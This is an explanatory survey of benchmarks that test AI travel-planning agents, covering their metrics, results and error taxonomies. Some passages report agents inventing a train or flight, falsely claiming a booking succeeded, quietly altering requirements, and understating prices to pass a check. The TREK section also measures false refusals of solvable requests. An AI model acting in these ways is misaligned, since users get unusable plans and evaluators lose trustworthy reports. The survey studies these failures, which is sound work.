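The agent has to infer the four-hour minimum at the bunker, because the family's request doesn't state it. The guides recommend different lengths for quick and thorough visits, and the children's interest in German history suggests they would want a thorough one. An agent that allows two hours breaks a hard constraint, but not one it was given plainly.

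### Three measures of success

The feasibility rate is the share of trips for which the agent's plan meets every hard constraint. If *N* is the number of trips and *F* is the set of trips with such plans, the rate is |*F*|/*N*.

The violation rate is the share of hard constraints that a plan breaks, averaged over all trips. The Berlin trip has 12 hard constraints, so a plan that breaks one of them has a violation rate of 8.3%, even though it counts as a failure in the feasibility rate.

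The third measure, which Wang and colleagues call "Optimality | Feasible", is the average share of soft constraints that feasible plans meet. It can rest on very few plans. Qwen-3-A235B's 60%, for instance, comes from four plans.

Programs do all the checking, and they may be slightly too lenient or too strict. The checks Wang and colleagues list cover entry times, visit lengths and early arrival, but none compares a planned journey with the table of travel times, so a plan with an impossibly short taxi ride might pass. The answer key for the Berlin trip specifies exact entry times, so a different schedule that also worked would fail.

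### What the models achieved

The table gives percentages for the text version and then, for the first seven models, which can take in images, the screenshot version.

| Model | Feasible plans | Hard constraints broken | Soft constraints met in feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67 → 19.33 | 21.92 → 33.18 | 85.34 → 76.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33 → 14.00 | 25.76 → 30.86 | 73.22 → 77.61 |
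| GPT-5.1 | 16.67 → 2.67 | 32.85 → 47.98 | 83.80 → 75.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67 → 8.00 | 32.87 → 40.10 | 77.34 → 80.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00 → 2.67 | 34.43 → 44.51 | 59.77 → 55.00 |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 8.67 → 4.00 | 37.79 → 46.63 | 77.18 → 63.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.00 → 1.33 | 41.14 → 52.71 | 83.19 → 60.00 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 14.00 | 34.16 | 70.63 |
| GLM-4.6 | 8.00 | 43.44 | 64.16 |
| Qwen-3-A235B | 2.67 | 50.47 | 60.00 |

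Five people with graduate-level education attempted a sample of 30 trips. They produced feasible plans 77.86% of the time and broke 6.48% of the hard constraints. They met 84.76% of the soft constraints in their feasible plans, about the same as GPT-5.2 did from text. GPT-5.2 was therefore weak at building a workable schedule, but when it built one, it usually got the prices and the hotel right.

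Every model did worse with screenshots than with text. GPT-5.1 had the largest drop, from 25 feasible trips to 4. But even with text, the best model failed on two-thirds of the trips, so misread images cannot be the main cause of failure.

The failures also came in clusters. If GPT-5.2 had a 22% chance of breaking each hard constraint, independently of the others, about 11% of its plans would be feasible. The actual figure was 33%, so it must have broken several constraints on some trips and none on others. This pattern could come from one bad booking that upsets the rest of the day, large differences in difficulty between trips, or malformed answers that fail every check.

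The models had the most trouble with entry times. On average, seven models working from text got every entry time right on 27% of trips, every visit length right on 42%, and every early arrival right on 40%. For GPT-5.2, whether a plan was feasible depended almost entirely on entry times. It got them all right on 51 trips, and 49 of its plans were feasible. GPT-5.1 got them all right on 53 trips but had only 25 feasible plans, so at least 28 of those trips failed for some other reason.

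ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists WorldTravel as an internal benchmark. A leaderboard page, Wizwand's *Economically Valuable Fields on WorldTravel* (2026), reports scores higher than the feasibility rates above, but the two are not comparable because the leaderboard scores are for the best of five attempts. GPT-5 scores 56.4 from text and 45.9 from screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 44.5 from text, compared with a feasibility rate of 8%.

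All these models date from 2025. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Max, on planning trips for groups of travellers. No model succeeded more than 12% of the time at producing an itinerary that passed all nine checks on transport, lodging, scheduling and costs. However, the agent also had to find out each traveller's wishes in a group chat, so the result does not show how the newer models would do on WorldTravel.

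### When the agent has all the figures

A plan can fail because the agent never found the right facts or because it could not build a schedule from them. In an ablation to separate these causes, Wang and colleagues gave five models the available entry times, opening hours, visit lengths, journey times and arrival buffers in one structured file. This file supplies the values of conditions that are all binding, whereas the gold labels in FTF-Bench mark which conditions are binding.

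They ran the test on 30 trips, which they describe as the most tightly linked in the benchmark.

| Model | Feasible trips out of 30, standard → with the file | Hard constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 → 11 | 18.16% → 20.64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 → 5 | 32.28% → 29.40% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3 → 3 | 38.62% → 34.32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 → 6 | 38.94% → 33.74% |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 4 → 1 | 37.16% → 33.13% |

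GPT-5.2 stayed at 36.67%. Four of the five models broke somewhat fewer constraints, but this hardly increased the number of feasible plans. Each trip is worth 3.3 points, so Doubao's drop from 13.33% to 3.33% is a difference of three trips. With so few trips, the test could easily miss a real improvement of ten points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning is a bottleneck even with "perfect parameter access". The result does show that looking up facts is not GPT-5.2's only problem, because it failed on 19 trips even when given the file. The model also had less to do in this test, since the instructions were to ignore prices and hotel preferences.

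But "perfect" is too strong, because the models still had to infer from the request whether the user wanted a brief or a thorough visit, which determined the minimum length. The ablation also required every visit to end before the venue closes, whereas the standard test lets a visit run past closing time if the booking page offers the entry time, unless the user objects. A plan that is correct under the standard instructions could therefore be wrong under the new ones. Wang and colleagues do not break down the remaining failures by type, so it is unclear how many came from inferred visit lengths and how many from times stated in the file.

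The test may also have used the benchmark's Berlin trips rather than the most tightly linked ones. Its 30 trips are supposed to have five timed entries each, the most in the benchmark. Yet the five models averaged 18.0% on them under standard conditions, slightly more than their 17.3% on all 150 trips. Five timed entries, each with a minimum visit, would also make at least ten hard constraints, and GPT-5.2 scored only 13.5% on trips with ten or eleven. An appendix describes the file as covering Berlin, which has exactly 30 trips.

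### Do preferences crowd out requirements?

In another ablation, Wang and colleagues told four models to ignore the soft constraints and concentrate on a workable schedule for each of the 150 trips. If working on preferences distracts a model from requirements, this instruction should raise its feasibility rate.

| Model | Feasible from text (%), standard → hard constraints only | Feasible from screenshots (%), standard → hard constraints only |
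|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67 → 33.33 | 19.33 → 21.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67 → 20.00 | 2.67 → 8.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67 → 17.33 | 8.00 → 6.00 |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 8.67 → 18.00 | 4.00 → 10.00 |

Removing the soft constraints gained GPT-5.2 only one trip from text and three from screenshots, so they had almost nothing to do with its failures. The effect differed for other models. Gemini 3 Pro got worse with screenshots, while Doubao more than doubled its score in both versions and GPT-5.1 more than tripled its score from screenshots. Wang and colleagues report "consistent improvements" and a limited effect for models in general, but neither description fits all of these results. Doubao's gain from text, from 13 trips to 27, is larger than chance would usually produce, so the extra work of meeting soft constraints does seem to hurt some models.

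Part of the gain may come from a reminder. The new instructions open with a checklist of the time rules, including the arrival buffers, which the standard instructions do not mention. A model that had left out those buffers would improve even if the soft constraints had never interfered. Adding the checklist while keeping the soft constraints would show how much of the gain comes from the reminder.

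WorldTravel also tests only one way in which preferences could lead an agent to break requirements. Adding up ticket prices takes effort, but a correct total never requires a late arrival or a shorter visit. In the hotel example, an agent might choose the smoking room because it has all the extras the traveller wants. WorldTravel has no such conflict, so it cannot show whether an agent would break a hard requirement to satisfy a preference.

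### Number or interdependence?

Feasibility fell steeply as the number of hard constraints rose. The middle column below gives the average for the ten models working from text. The last column gives the feasibility expected if errors were independent and models had the same chance of meeting every constraint, about 86%, a figure fitted to the result for the shortest trips.

| Hard constraints | Feasible plans | Expected from number alone |
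|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | 36% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | 27% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 19% |
| 12–13 | 3.1% | 14% |

The decline is much steeper than it would be if longer trips simply had more constraints to fail. Their constraints must also be harder to meet, or the errors on them must somehow be connected. One plausible explanation is that each added booking limits the times left for the others. However, the longer trips are not the shorter ones with constraints added, so they may also include more timed entries or require more guesses about visit length.

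Wang and colleagues see a capacity limit at about ten constraints. GPT-5.2's results fit that limit, staying above 40% up to nine constraints and then dropping to 13.5%. The average had already halved by eight or nine constraints, so weaker models start to decline earlier.

A better test would hold the number of constraints fixed and vary how much they depend on each other. For example, the researchers could keep the Berlin trip's 12 constraints but reopen some of the blocked entry times. If models then succeeded much more often, interdependence would be the main problem.

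Agents also break requirements that involve no scheduling. In *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to pick out every place to stay that met the user's conditions on room type and house rules, leaving aside budget and minimum stay. GPT-4o scored 99.89% and DeepSeek 99.78% at extracting a fixed set of conditions from requests in the TravelPlanner benchmark. But even with a correct list of the conditions, GPT-4o found exactly the right set of places only 18% of the time and DeepSeek 24%. Without the list, the figures were 9% and 10%.

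An exact match is a demanding standard, because a model fails it by overlooking a single suitable flat, which breaks no requirement. But about a quarter of the places each model selected with the list were unsuitable. The models could state the conditions correctly and still misapply them to a list of options, even though each choice was independent of the others.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for ChinaTravel, a trip-planning benchmark that checks user requirements separately from practical rules. An agent using GPT-4o met 72.4% of the individual user requirements, but only 32.5% of its plans met all of a user's requirements. None of its plans passed all the practical checks. GPT-4o is older than the models in WorldTravel, so these rates are better evidence of the kind of error than of how common it is now.

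### Why agents leave their mistakes in place

Zhang and several of the same colleagues followed this with a diagnostic study, *Revisiting the Travel Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026). According to Cheng and colleagues, it attributes the remaining failures to weak inference of implicit constraints and ineffective self-correction. The bunker's four-hour minimum is an implicit constraint. Poor self-correction could explain failures on explicit constraints, because an agent that checked its plan against the request could repair it.

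One such failure appears in *PIVOT* (2026), which presents a method for repairing agents' plans. A user travelling between Urumqi and Shanghai explicitly asked for a return flight that arrived between 14:00 and 18:00, but the agent accepted the first flight it found. Three more tool calls turned up a flight that met the requirement, and the plan's score rose from 0.125 to 0.750.

In another case from *PIVOT*, the user wanted a train from Hangzhou to Shaoxing that left between 6:00 and 7:00. The search returned an incomplete list with a single train, at 16:30, so the agent invented one at 6:40. The resulting plan had five errors. It scheduled the user's required visit to the Keyan Scenic Area for 17:35, after closing time, and allowed 50 minutes when the visit needs at least two and a half hours. Repairing the plan took eight more tool calls, including a new search for trains.

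*VeriTrip* (2026), a travel benchmark that uses unstructured web pages, reports the same habit. When a search result conflicts with a constraint, agents often put that result in the plan instead of searching again. The evidence comes from selected cases, so it does not show how often another search would have solved the problem.

Searching again may not be enough when the mistake lies in an earlier decision. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chose a destination, then found that no accommodation there offered a private room and allowed parties. It should have chosen another city but did not. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) attributes such conflicts to planning step by step, because each step considers only local constraints and not the whole trip. In the Berlin example, an agent with this weakness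 might keep the 11:00 museum booking and cut lunch short when it should move the booking to 10:00.

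## How is an invalid answer told apart from a broken requirement?

Benchmarks separate invalid answers from broken requirements by checking in stages. They first check that the agent delivered something a program can read, then that the plan could work in practice, and only then that it meets the user's requirements. If an agent returns nothing, or a file no program can open, there is no evidence that it understood the request or that it broke a requirement.

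Separating invalid answers from broken requirements helps developers see what to fix. If a booking fails because the agent wrote "two" where the site expects the digit 2, clearer instructions about non-smoking rooms will not help. The distinction also affects how agents score. If every unusable answer counts as a violation, an agent that makes formatting mistakes appears to ignore the user's wishes. Leaving unusable answers out of the score favours an agent that gives up on difficult requests.

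### Five kinds of invalid output

The table lists the checks in the order in which a program can make them.

| Check | What goes wrong | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The agent returns nothing | It repeats the same search until it runs out of steps |
| Format | No program can read the answer | It leaves out the field that names the room |
| Existence | The answer names something that does not exist | It recommends "Room E" |
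| Tool call | The tools reject the action | It tries to book for "two" guests, but the site accepts only digits |
| Physical possibility | Nobody could carry out the plan | It leaves one hour for a three-hour journey to the hotel |

The order of the checks matters because each one needs the results of earlier ones. For instance, a program cannot look up a room until it can read the room's name.

Physically impossible plans are a borderline case. A program can still check whether an impossible plan keeps to the budget, which it can't do when the plan is missing. WorldTravel counts a visit to a closed museum as a broken hard constraint, while the benchmarks below put it in a separate category. Two benchmarks may therefore report different violation rates only because they classify impossible plans differently.

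### TravelPlanner's measures

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced measures that many later tests use. The benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent has six search tools and 30 steps to deliver a plan. People wrote a working plan for every request, so an agent that delivers nothing is always wrong.

The user's hard constraints cover the budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. The eight commonsense constraints require, for example, that everything in the plan exists in the database, that no key detail is missing, and that the traveller does not eat at the same restaurant twice.

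The last column gives the 2024 results for GPT-4-Turbo on the 1,000 test requests.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Share of requests for which the agent delivers a plan in time | 93.1% |
| Commonsense, per constraint | Share of all commonsense constraints that the plans pass | 63.3% |
| Commonsense, per plan | Share of plans that pass all their commonsense constraints | 2.0% |
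| Hard, per constraint | Share of all hard constraints that the plans pass | 10.5% |
| Hard, per plan | Share of plans that pass all their hard constraints | 5.5% |
| Final pass rate | Share of plans that pass every constraint of both kinds | 0.6% |

The paper calls the per-constraint rate "micro" and the per-plan rate "macro". If *P* is the set of plans, *C*ₚ the set of constraints on plan *p*, and *k*ₚ the number it passes, the micro rate is Σ*k*ₚ / Σ|*C*ₚ|. The macro rate is the number of plans that pass every constraint (*k*ₚ = |*C*ₚ|), divided by |*P*|. If one plan passes all four of its constraints and another passes two of four, the micro rate is 75% and the macro rate is 50%.

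Invented details explain much more of the 0.6% than missing plans do. GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan for most requests, but only 31% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, passed the check that everything in them existed.

Xie and colleagues describe two failures that show the difference between an invalid answer and a broken requirement. One agent kept searching for flights in 2023, although the database covered only 2022. It found none and put a made-up flight, F1234567, in the plan. The other agent had a budget of $3,000 and noticed that its plan cost more. It saved a few dollars on meals but kept the same flights and hotel, and its final plan cost $3,216. This agent understood the limit and broke it, but we can't tell from the fake flight whether the first agent understood its user's budget.

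TravelPlanner's categories do not exactly match this distinction. An invented flight and a repeated restaurant both break a commonsense constraint, but only the invented flight makes the plan unusable. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures invented attractions, visits outside opening hours and missed connections separately from one another and from compliance with the user's budget, dates and party size.

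### Where scores stand now

The 0.6% score is now out of date. On the same test set, a model with just 7 billion parameters scored 62.8% after the training described in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which divides the planning among several agents, reached 52.65%, and *ATLAS* reached 35%. Specialized training or design still seems to matter, because the general-purpose model Kimi-K2.5 scored below 15%.

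Other systems have higher reported scores on smaller sets of 180 requests. *AutoRefine* (2026) reports 80.56%, and *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* reports 91.67% on the validation set. That set does not appear to be easier overall, since the larger HiMAP-Travel model scored almost the same on it (52.78%) as on the test set.

How researchers define the final pass rate can change the ranking of such systems. Xie and colleagues define it as a share of all tested plans, but *ATLAS* describes it as a share of delivered plans. ATLAS scores the same either way because it delivered a plan every time. The definition does affect the score of an older system that the Behavior Forest researchers re-ran, which delivers a plan only if it can satisfy all the commonsense constraints. That system delivered plans for 90% of requests and passed on 85% of all requests. Counting only delivered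 plans would raise its score to 94.4%, ahead of Behavior Forest's 91.67%.

### When another model tidies the answer

Agents in TravelPlanner write their plans as ordinary text, which a checking program cannot reliably read, so GPT-4-Turbo first rewrites each plan in a fixed format. *TREK* (2026), another trip-planning benchmark, points out that the final score then depends partly on this rewriting.

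The rewriting can hide errors because GPT-4-Turbo is instructed to make the city listed for each day match the destination of that day's transport. If an agent writes that the traveller is in Tucson on a day when the flight goes to Phoenix, the new version may list Phoenix, removing the contradiction before any program checks for it.

The rewriting can also create errors. If GPT-4-Turbo misspells a restaurant's name, the program will not find it in the database and will count it as invented by the agent. Comparing a sample of rewritten plans with the originals would show how often each problem occurs. The 7-billion-parameter model's score has the same uncertainty, because a separate model formatted its plans for checking.

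Other researchers require the agent to format its own plan. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) counts a plan as delivered only if it fits a fixed structure and arrives within 30 steps, and *Behavior2Trip* (2026) also requires a valid structure. This prevents hidden repairs, but a good plan can count as undelivered because of a missing bracket, so a 90% delivery rate is harder to achieve under these rules than in the original benchmark.

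### Writing requirements as small programs

TravelPlanner can check only its five types of user requirement and cannot express a limit on meal costs alone or a deadline for arriving in a city. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also argue in *ChinaTravel* that TravelPlanner's template-based requests had become too easy for systems that pass the requirements to a solver, one of which reached 97% within months.

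Their benchmark covers trips among ten Chinese cities and includes requests from 1,154 people. It divides the rules into three groups:

- **Environment rules** determine whether the plan could work. There are 25 of them, and they require, for example, that places exist in the right city and that times and transport are correct.
- **Logical requirements** are the user's hard requirements.
- **Preferences** are quantities to maximize or minimize, such as the number of attractions visited.

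A small formal language, similar to the programming language Python, expresses the logical requirements and preferences. It has basic functions for properties such as an activity's type, cost and time, which researchers can combine to write new requirements without building a new checker. One of the paper's examples limits the total cost of meals to 1,000 yuan. With different variable names, it looks like this:

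```
total = 0
for act in allactivities(plan):
    kind = activity_type(act)
    if kind == "breakfast" or kind == "lunch" or kind == "dinner":
        total = total + activity_cost(act)
return total <= 1000
```

The program adds up the cost of every meal and returns "true" if the total is within the limit. The table shows its results for two invented plans, with the second listed once with correct prices and once with false ones.

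| | Breakfast | Museum | Lunch | Dinner | Meal total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 60 | 150 | 280 | 540 | 880 | True |
| Plan 2 | 60 | 150 | 340 | 680 | 1,080 | False |
| Plan 2 with a false dinner price | 60 | 150 | 340 | 500 | 900 | True |

The museum ticket does not count towards the limit, so Plan 1 passes even though the whole day costs 1,030 yuan. Plan 2 fails unless the agent understates the price of dinner. With the false price, the plan appears to meet the user's requirement but breaks the environment rule that prices must be accurate.

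To prevent agents from gaining credit this way, Shao and colleagues add a conditional logical pass rate. It counts the requirements a plan meets only if the plan passes every environment rule, then divides the total by the number of requirements in all plans. The plan with the false dinner price therefore adds nothing to the total. On 300 easy requests, a GPT-4o agent that had seen one worked example met every user requirement in 70.6% of cases, but its conditional rate was zero because none of its plans passed all the environment rules.

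### Which check do agents fail?

The published pass rates show how many plans fail at each stage. The table gives the percentage of real users' requests that end in each outcome.

| Agent | No readable plan | Breaks an environment rule | Breaks only user requirements | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a worked example | 3.9 | 96.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shao and colleagues' search program with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 23.3 |
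| Behavior Forest | 3.3 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 68.8 |

The first row covers 154 requests, the second covers a separate set of 1,000, and the third also uses requests from people, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the pattern of failures is very different. GPT-4o nearly always delivered a plan that could not work. The search program rarely did, but it delivered nothing for more than half of the requests. Only about a quarter of its failures were usable plans that broke a user requirement.

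Some of the missing plans may still result from misreading. In the search program, a language model translates the request into the formal language, and the program then has five minutes to find a plan that satisfies it. If the translation adds a requirement the user never set, there may be no such plan. The benchmark would then record a failed delivery, although the original mistake was over-constraining. When Shao and colleagues supplied correct translations, which serve the same purpose as gold labels, the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 31.6%, so misreading explains some of the failures, but most remained.

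Repairing the format can also make a translation less faithful to the request. A syntax checker sent faulty translations back to the language model for up to five rounds. Formatting errors fell, but partly because several models dropped requirements, which left the translations valid but the search under-constrained. GPT-4o ended up with about two fewer requirements per request than DeepSeek-V3.

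To test preferences, Shao and colleagues took 50 easy requests that their program could already solve and added one of six preferences to each. Telling the language model about the preference improved the plans for five of the six, but not for keeping journeys to restaurants short.

### Classifying the whole record of actions

Two classifications use the agent's trajectory instead of its final plan, because the plan does not show how the agent arrived at it. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and the tools' replies.

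*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 trajectories, some safe and some with errors that have serious consequences, such as a mistaken payment. It sorts the errors into five categories and twelve subtypes. One subtype covers actions that contradict the user's explicit instructions or limits, such as booking a smoking room for someone who ruled it out. Another covers calls to tools that do not exist or calls with invalid details, such as entering the number of guests as "two" instead of 2.

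When one step contains several errors, annotators use a fixed order to choose the label. They check whether the user authorized the action, then whether the tools could perform it, and then facts, procedure and progress. A step that both breaks a user's limit and contains an invalid call is therefore labeled as a broken limit. ChinaTravel's conditional rate uses the opposite order, counting the user's requirements only once the plan has proved workable.

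Three reviewers voted to accept or reject each trajectory for the synthetic part of HINTBench. Pairs of reviewers agreed 80.76% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.54. The researchers kept only the trajectories that all three accepted, so the benchmark probably contains fewer ambiguous cases than real records would.

Language models were much worse than people at finding and labelling the errors. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses errors or reports false ones. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right label and is within three steps of the true error.

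| | Five categories | Twelve subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.62 | 73.20 |
| Best model | 45.88 | 36.74 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The people had trained with the annotation guidelines, while the models' instructions did not include the full order of priority for choosing between labels. A model could therefore find the right step, identify a real error in it and still be marked wrong for its choice of label. But the best model scored only about 60 even when labels were not scored, so many of its mistakes were in locating the error.

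Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the cause of failure in 170 unsuccessful trajectories. They label only the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent never recovers. Three of their nine categories correspond closely to the distinctions here:

- In **intent–plan misalignment**, the agent misreads the user's goal or limits and makes the wrong plan.
- In **instruction or plan adherence failure**, it has the right plan or instructions but does not follow them.
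- In **invalid invocation**, it makes a tool call with missing or malformed details.

When the percentages are converted to counts, 52 critical failures came from misinterpreting what a tool returned, 41 from not following instructions or the plan, 13 from misread intent, and only one from an invalid call. Invalid calls are probably rare among critical failures because tools usually return an error message, so the agent can correct itself. Counting every rejected call would make invalid calls look like a more important cause of failure.

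Human annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30 trajectories (average kappa 0.89). Labelling all 170 took 62.5 hours, so Barke and colleagues also built an automatic system. It checks each step against rules derived from the tools, any written policy and the trajectory itself. A model judge then uses the list of broken rules to choose the critical step and category. The system's success rate was 75% higher than that of earlier methods for locating the critical step, and 30% higher than that of the judge alone for choosing the category. These are relative gains, not rates of agreement with the human labels.

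### One failed booking, five possible labels

Suppose a traveller asks for a non-smoking room for two, and the agent's record contains these steps:

1. The agent notes that the room must be non-smoking.
2. It finds Rooms A to D and tries to book Room D, which allows smoking. It enters "two" as the number of guests.
3. The site rejects the booking because it accepts only digits.
4. The agent tells the traveller that it has booked Room D.

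The recorded failure depends on what the researchers check, and in what order.

| Method | Recorded failure |
|---|---|
| Check only the room named in the final message | Violation, because Room D allows smoking |
| Check only the site's list of bookings | Nothing delivered, because there is no booking |
| Check tool calls before user requirements | Invalid output, because the site rejected the call |
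| Use the HINTBench order for step 2 | Breach of an explicit user limit |
| Find the critical failure, as in AgentRx | Probably failure to follow instructions |

The last label requires judgement, because step 2 contains two errors and the agent corrects neither. The note in step 1 is evidence against misread intent, because it shows the agent knew the room had to be non-smoking. HINTBench would also label step 4 as a false report of success.

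A developer who saw only "invalid output" might teach the agent to enter digits and change nothing else. The next booking would go through, and the traveller would get a smoking room. The benchmark would record fewer invalid outputs and more violations, even though the agent was no more likely to choose a smoking room.

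## What do agents do when no option meets every hard requirement?

The best agents usually recognize an impossible request if their instructions tell them how to refuse one. On 267 impossible travel requests, GPT-5.6 refused and gave the right reason 97% of the time, while the weakest of the 15 models tested did so 23% of the time. Agents are less reliable without such instructions. When requirements conflicted in everyday tasks, 14 models explained the conflict and offered an alternative in only 43% of cases on average.

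### Five responses to an impossible request

Suppose the traveller in the hotel example needs a non-smoking room for four. Rooms A, B and C are too small, and Room D allows smoking. An agent could respond in five ways.

| Response | Example | Does it respect the hard requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The agent replies that no room is suitable. | Yes |
| Abstain and name the cause | It adds that the only room for four allows smoking. | Yes |
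| Offer an alternative openly | It explains the problem and asks whether the traveller would accept Room D. | Yes, if it waits for the answer |
| Quietly change the request | It recommends Room C, which sleeps three, and doesn't mention the fourth guest. | No |
| Pretend that the request was met | It recommends Room D and describes it as non-smoking. | No |

Explaining why no room is suitable helps the traveller decide what to do next. Someone who hears only that nothing is suitable may try another hotel, when two smaller rooms would have been fine. An unannounced change to a requirement is easier to spot than a false claim, because a careful reader may notice that Room C sleeps three. A traveller who is wrongly told that Room D is non-smoking may not discover the error until they arrive.

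An agent can honestly report that it cannot complete a request, but do so too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and only then reported the problem, which left the user without a flight. An agent therefore needs to check that the whole request is possible before it does anything irreversible.

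### How to prove that a request is impossible

To test refusals, researchers need requests that have no solution, which are harder to create than they seem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) builds impossible tasks by taking away abilities the agent needs. It notes that an obstacle may only make a task harder, because the agent may find another tool or strategy. *ATLAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of searches for local places such as restaurants, uses hard requirements that contradict one another, so no place can satisfy them all.

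*TREK* solves the problem by inventing the world in which the agent plans. Its database has 212,530 made-up flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities, and the instructions tell the agent to treat it as complete. Of the 800 trip requests, 533 are solvable and 267 are impossible. The impossible ones divide equally among three causes, with 89 requests each:

- **Missing item:** the traveller insists on a particular hotel, attraction or type of car that none of the cities on the trip has.
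- **Missing route:** the trip needs a direct flight between two cities, and the database has none.
- **Budget too low:** the budget is less than the lowest possible cost of the trip.

A program sets each budget after working out what the trip must cost. It calculates the price of the cheapest acceptable plan and a floor that no plan can go below. For an impossible request, it multiplies the floor by a random number between 0.55 and 0.92. For a solvable one, it multiplies the price of the cheapest plan by 1.02 to 1.10 (a tight budget) or by 1.35 to 1.80 (a loose one). If both the floor and the cheapest plan were $2,000, the budgets would fall in these ranges:

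| Type of request | Budget |
|---|---|
| Impossible | $1,100 to $1,840 |
| Solvable, tight | $2,040 to $2,200 |
| Solvable, loose | $2,700 to $3,600 |

The program that grades the agents then checks every request, and the benchmark includes only those that are solvable or impossible as intended. Each solvable request also comes with a plan that gets a full score, which proves that a solution exists.

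The impossible requests are impossible only under the benchmark's rules. In one example, a traveller wants to fly from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France, and the correct answer is that no route exists, because the agent's instructions rule out connecting flights. The traveller never rules them out, and a real travel agent would look for one.

### What the checker accepts

When an agent refuses, the checker recomputes the cause from the request and the database instead of relying on a stored label. It checks first for a missing item, then for a missing flight, and finally for a budget below the floor. The agent gets credit only if it names the right cause. The agent writes the reason in its own words and the checker uses no language model, so the checker could miss a correct reason phrased unusually.

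The checker applies four validity gates, rejecting any plan that books nothing, includes anything outside the database, leaves out an item the traveller named, or schedules most visits outside opening hours. Leaving out a named hotel violates the traveller's request, while the other three faults make a plan unusable, so rejection alone does not show which kind of error the agent made.

One of the rejected plans came from Nova-Pro, an Amazon model. It booked hotels listed in the database but added visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower of Thessaloniki, which exist in reality but not in the test's invented world. The visits broke the rules of the test, although they would do no harm on a real trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki.

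### Refusing is easier than planning

*TREK* counts a plan as fully correct only if it passes every gate and gets full marks on every check that applies to the trip. The checks cover named items, cities, budget, opening hours, travel times, the traveller's unstated needs and whether everything booked exists. The table gives percentages for eight of the 15 models. The last column, which the next part explains, is an upper limit on how often the model refused a solvable request.

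| Model | Correct refusals | Fully correct plans | Solvable requests refused, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93.6 | 17.1 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | 91.0 | 13.1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0 | 4.9 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7 | 10.5 | 13 |
| Nova-Pro | 59.9 | 0.0 | 16 |
| Nova-2-Lite | 28.8 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.2 | 0.4 | 34 |

Every model refused impossible requests far more reliably than it planned possible trips. A model can justify a refusal by finding a single missing flight, but to produce a valid plan it has to get everything right. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused as well as GLM-5, but 85% of its plans for solvable trips left too little time to get from one place to the next.

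The instructions also make refusing easier by listing the three possible causes and telling the agent to look up a hotel or attraction by name before reporting that it doesn't exist. A budget that is too low is probably the hardest cause to detect. One search can reveal that a hotel is missing, but the agent has to compare many combinations to know that none is within budget. The main results combine the three causes, so they don't show whether agents handled low budgets worse than the other two.

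### Do the best scores come from refusing too often?

An agent that refused every request could score well on the impossible ones. *TREK* does not report how often models refused solvable requests, but an appendix gives the share of all 800 requests on which each model failed to judge correctly whether a trip was possible. GPT-5.6 failed on 4.4%, or about 35 requests. Eight of those were impossible requests (3% of all the impossible ones), so about 27 were solvable. That puts its rate of false refusals at no more than about 5% of the 533 solvable requests. The true rate may be lower, because the model may have submitted nothing for some of the 27.

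By the same calculation, the four models in the table with the most correct refusals also made the fewest errors of this kind on solvable requests. Qwen3-Next-80B was worst at both. This suggests that good scores don't come from refusing too readily.

GPT-5.6's false refusals seem to be concentrated in trips to several cities. The benchmark applies each check to the same trips for every model, so a refused trip should also count as one with a missed city. GPT-5.6 missed a city on 0.4% of single-city trips and 9.6% of trips to several cities. Trips to several cities need more searches, and the agent can make only 15, so it may sometimes give up before it finds a plan that works.

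Refusing 5% of solvable requests could matter more in practice than in the test, where a third of the requests are impossible. If only 50 of 1,000 real requests were impossible, GPT-5.6 would correctly refuse about 48 of them, but it could also refuse up to 48 of the 950 solvable ones. Up to half of its refusals would then be wrong.

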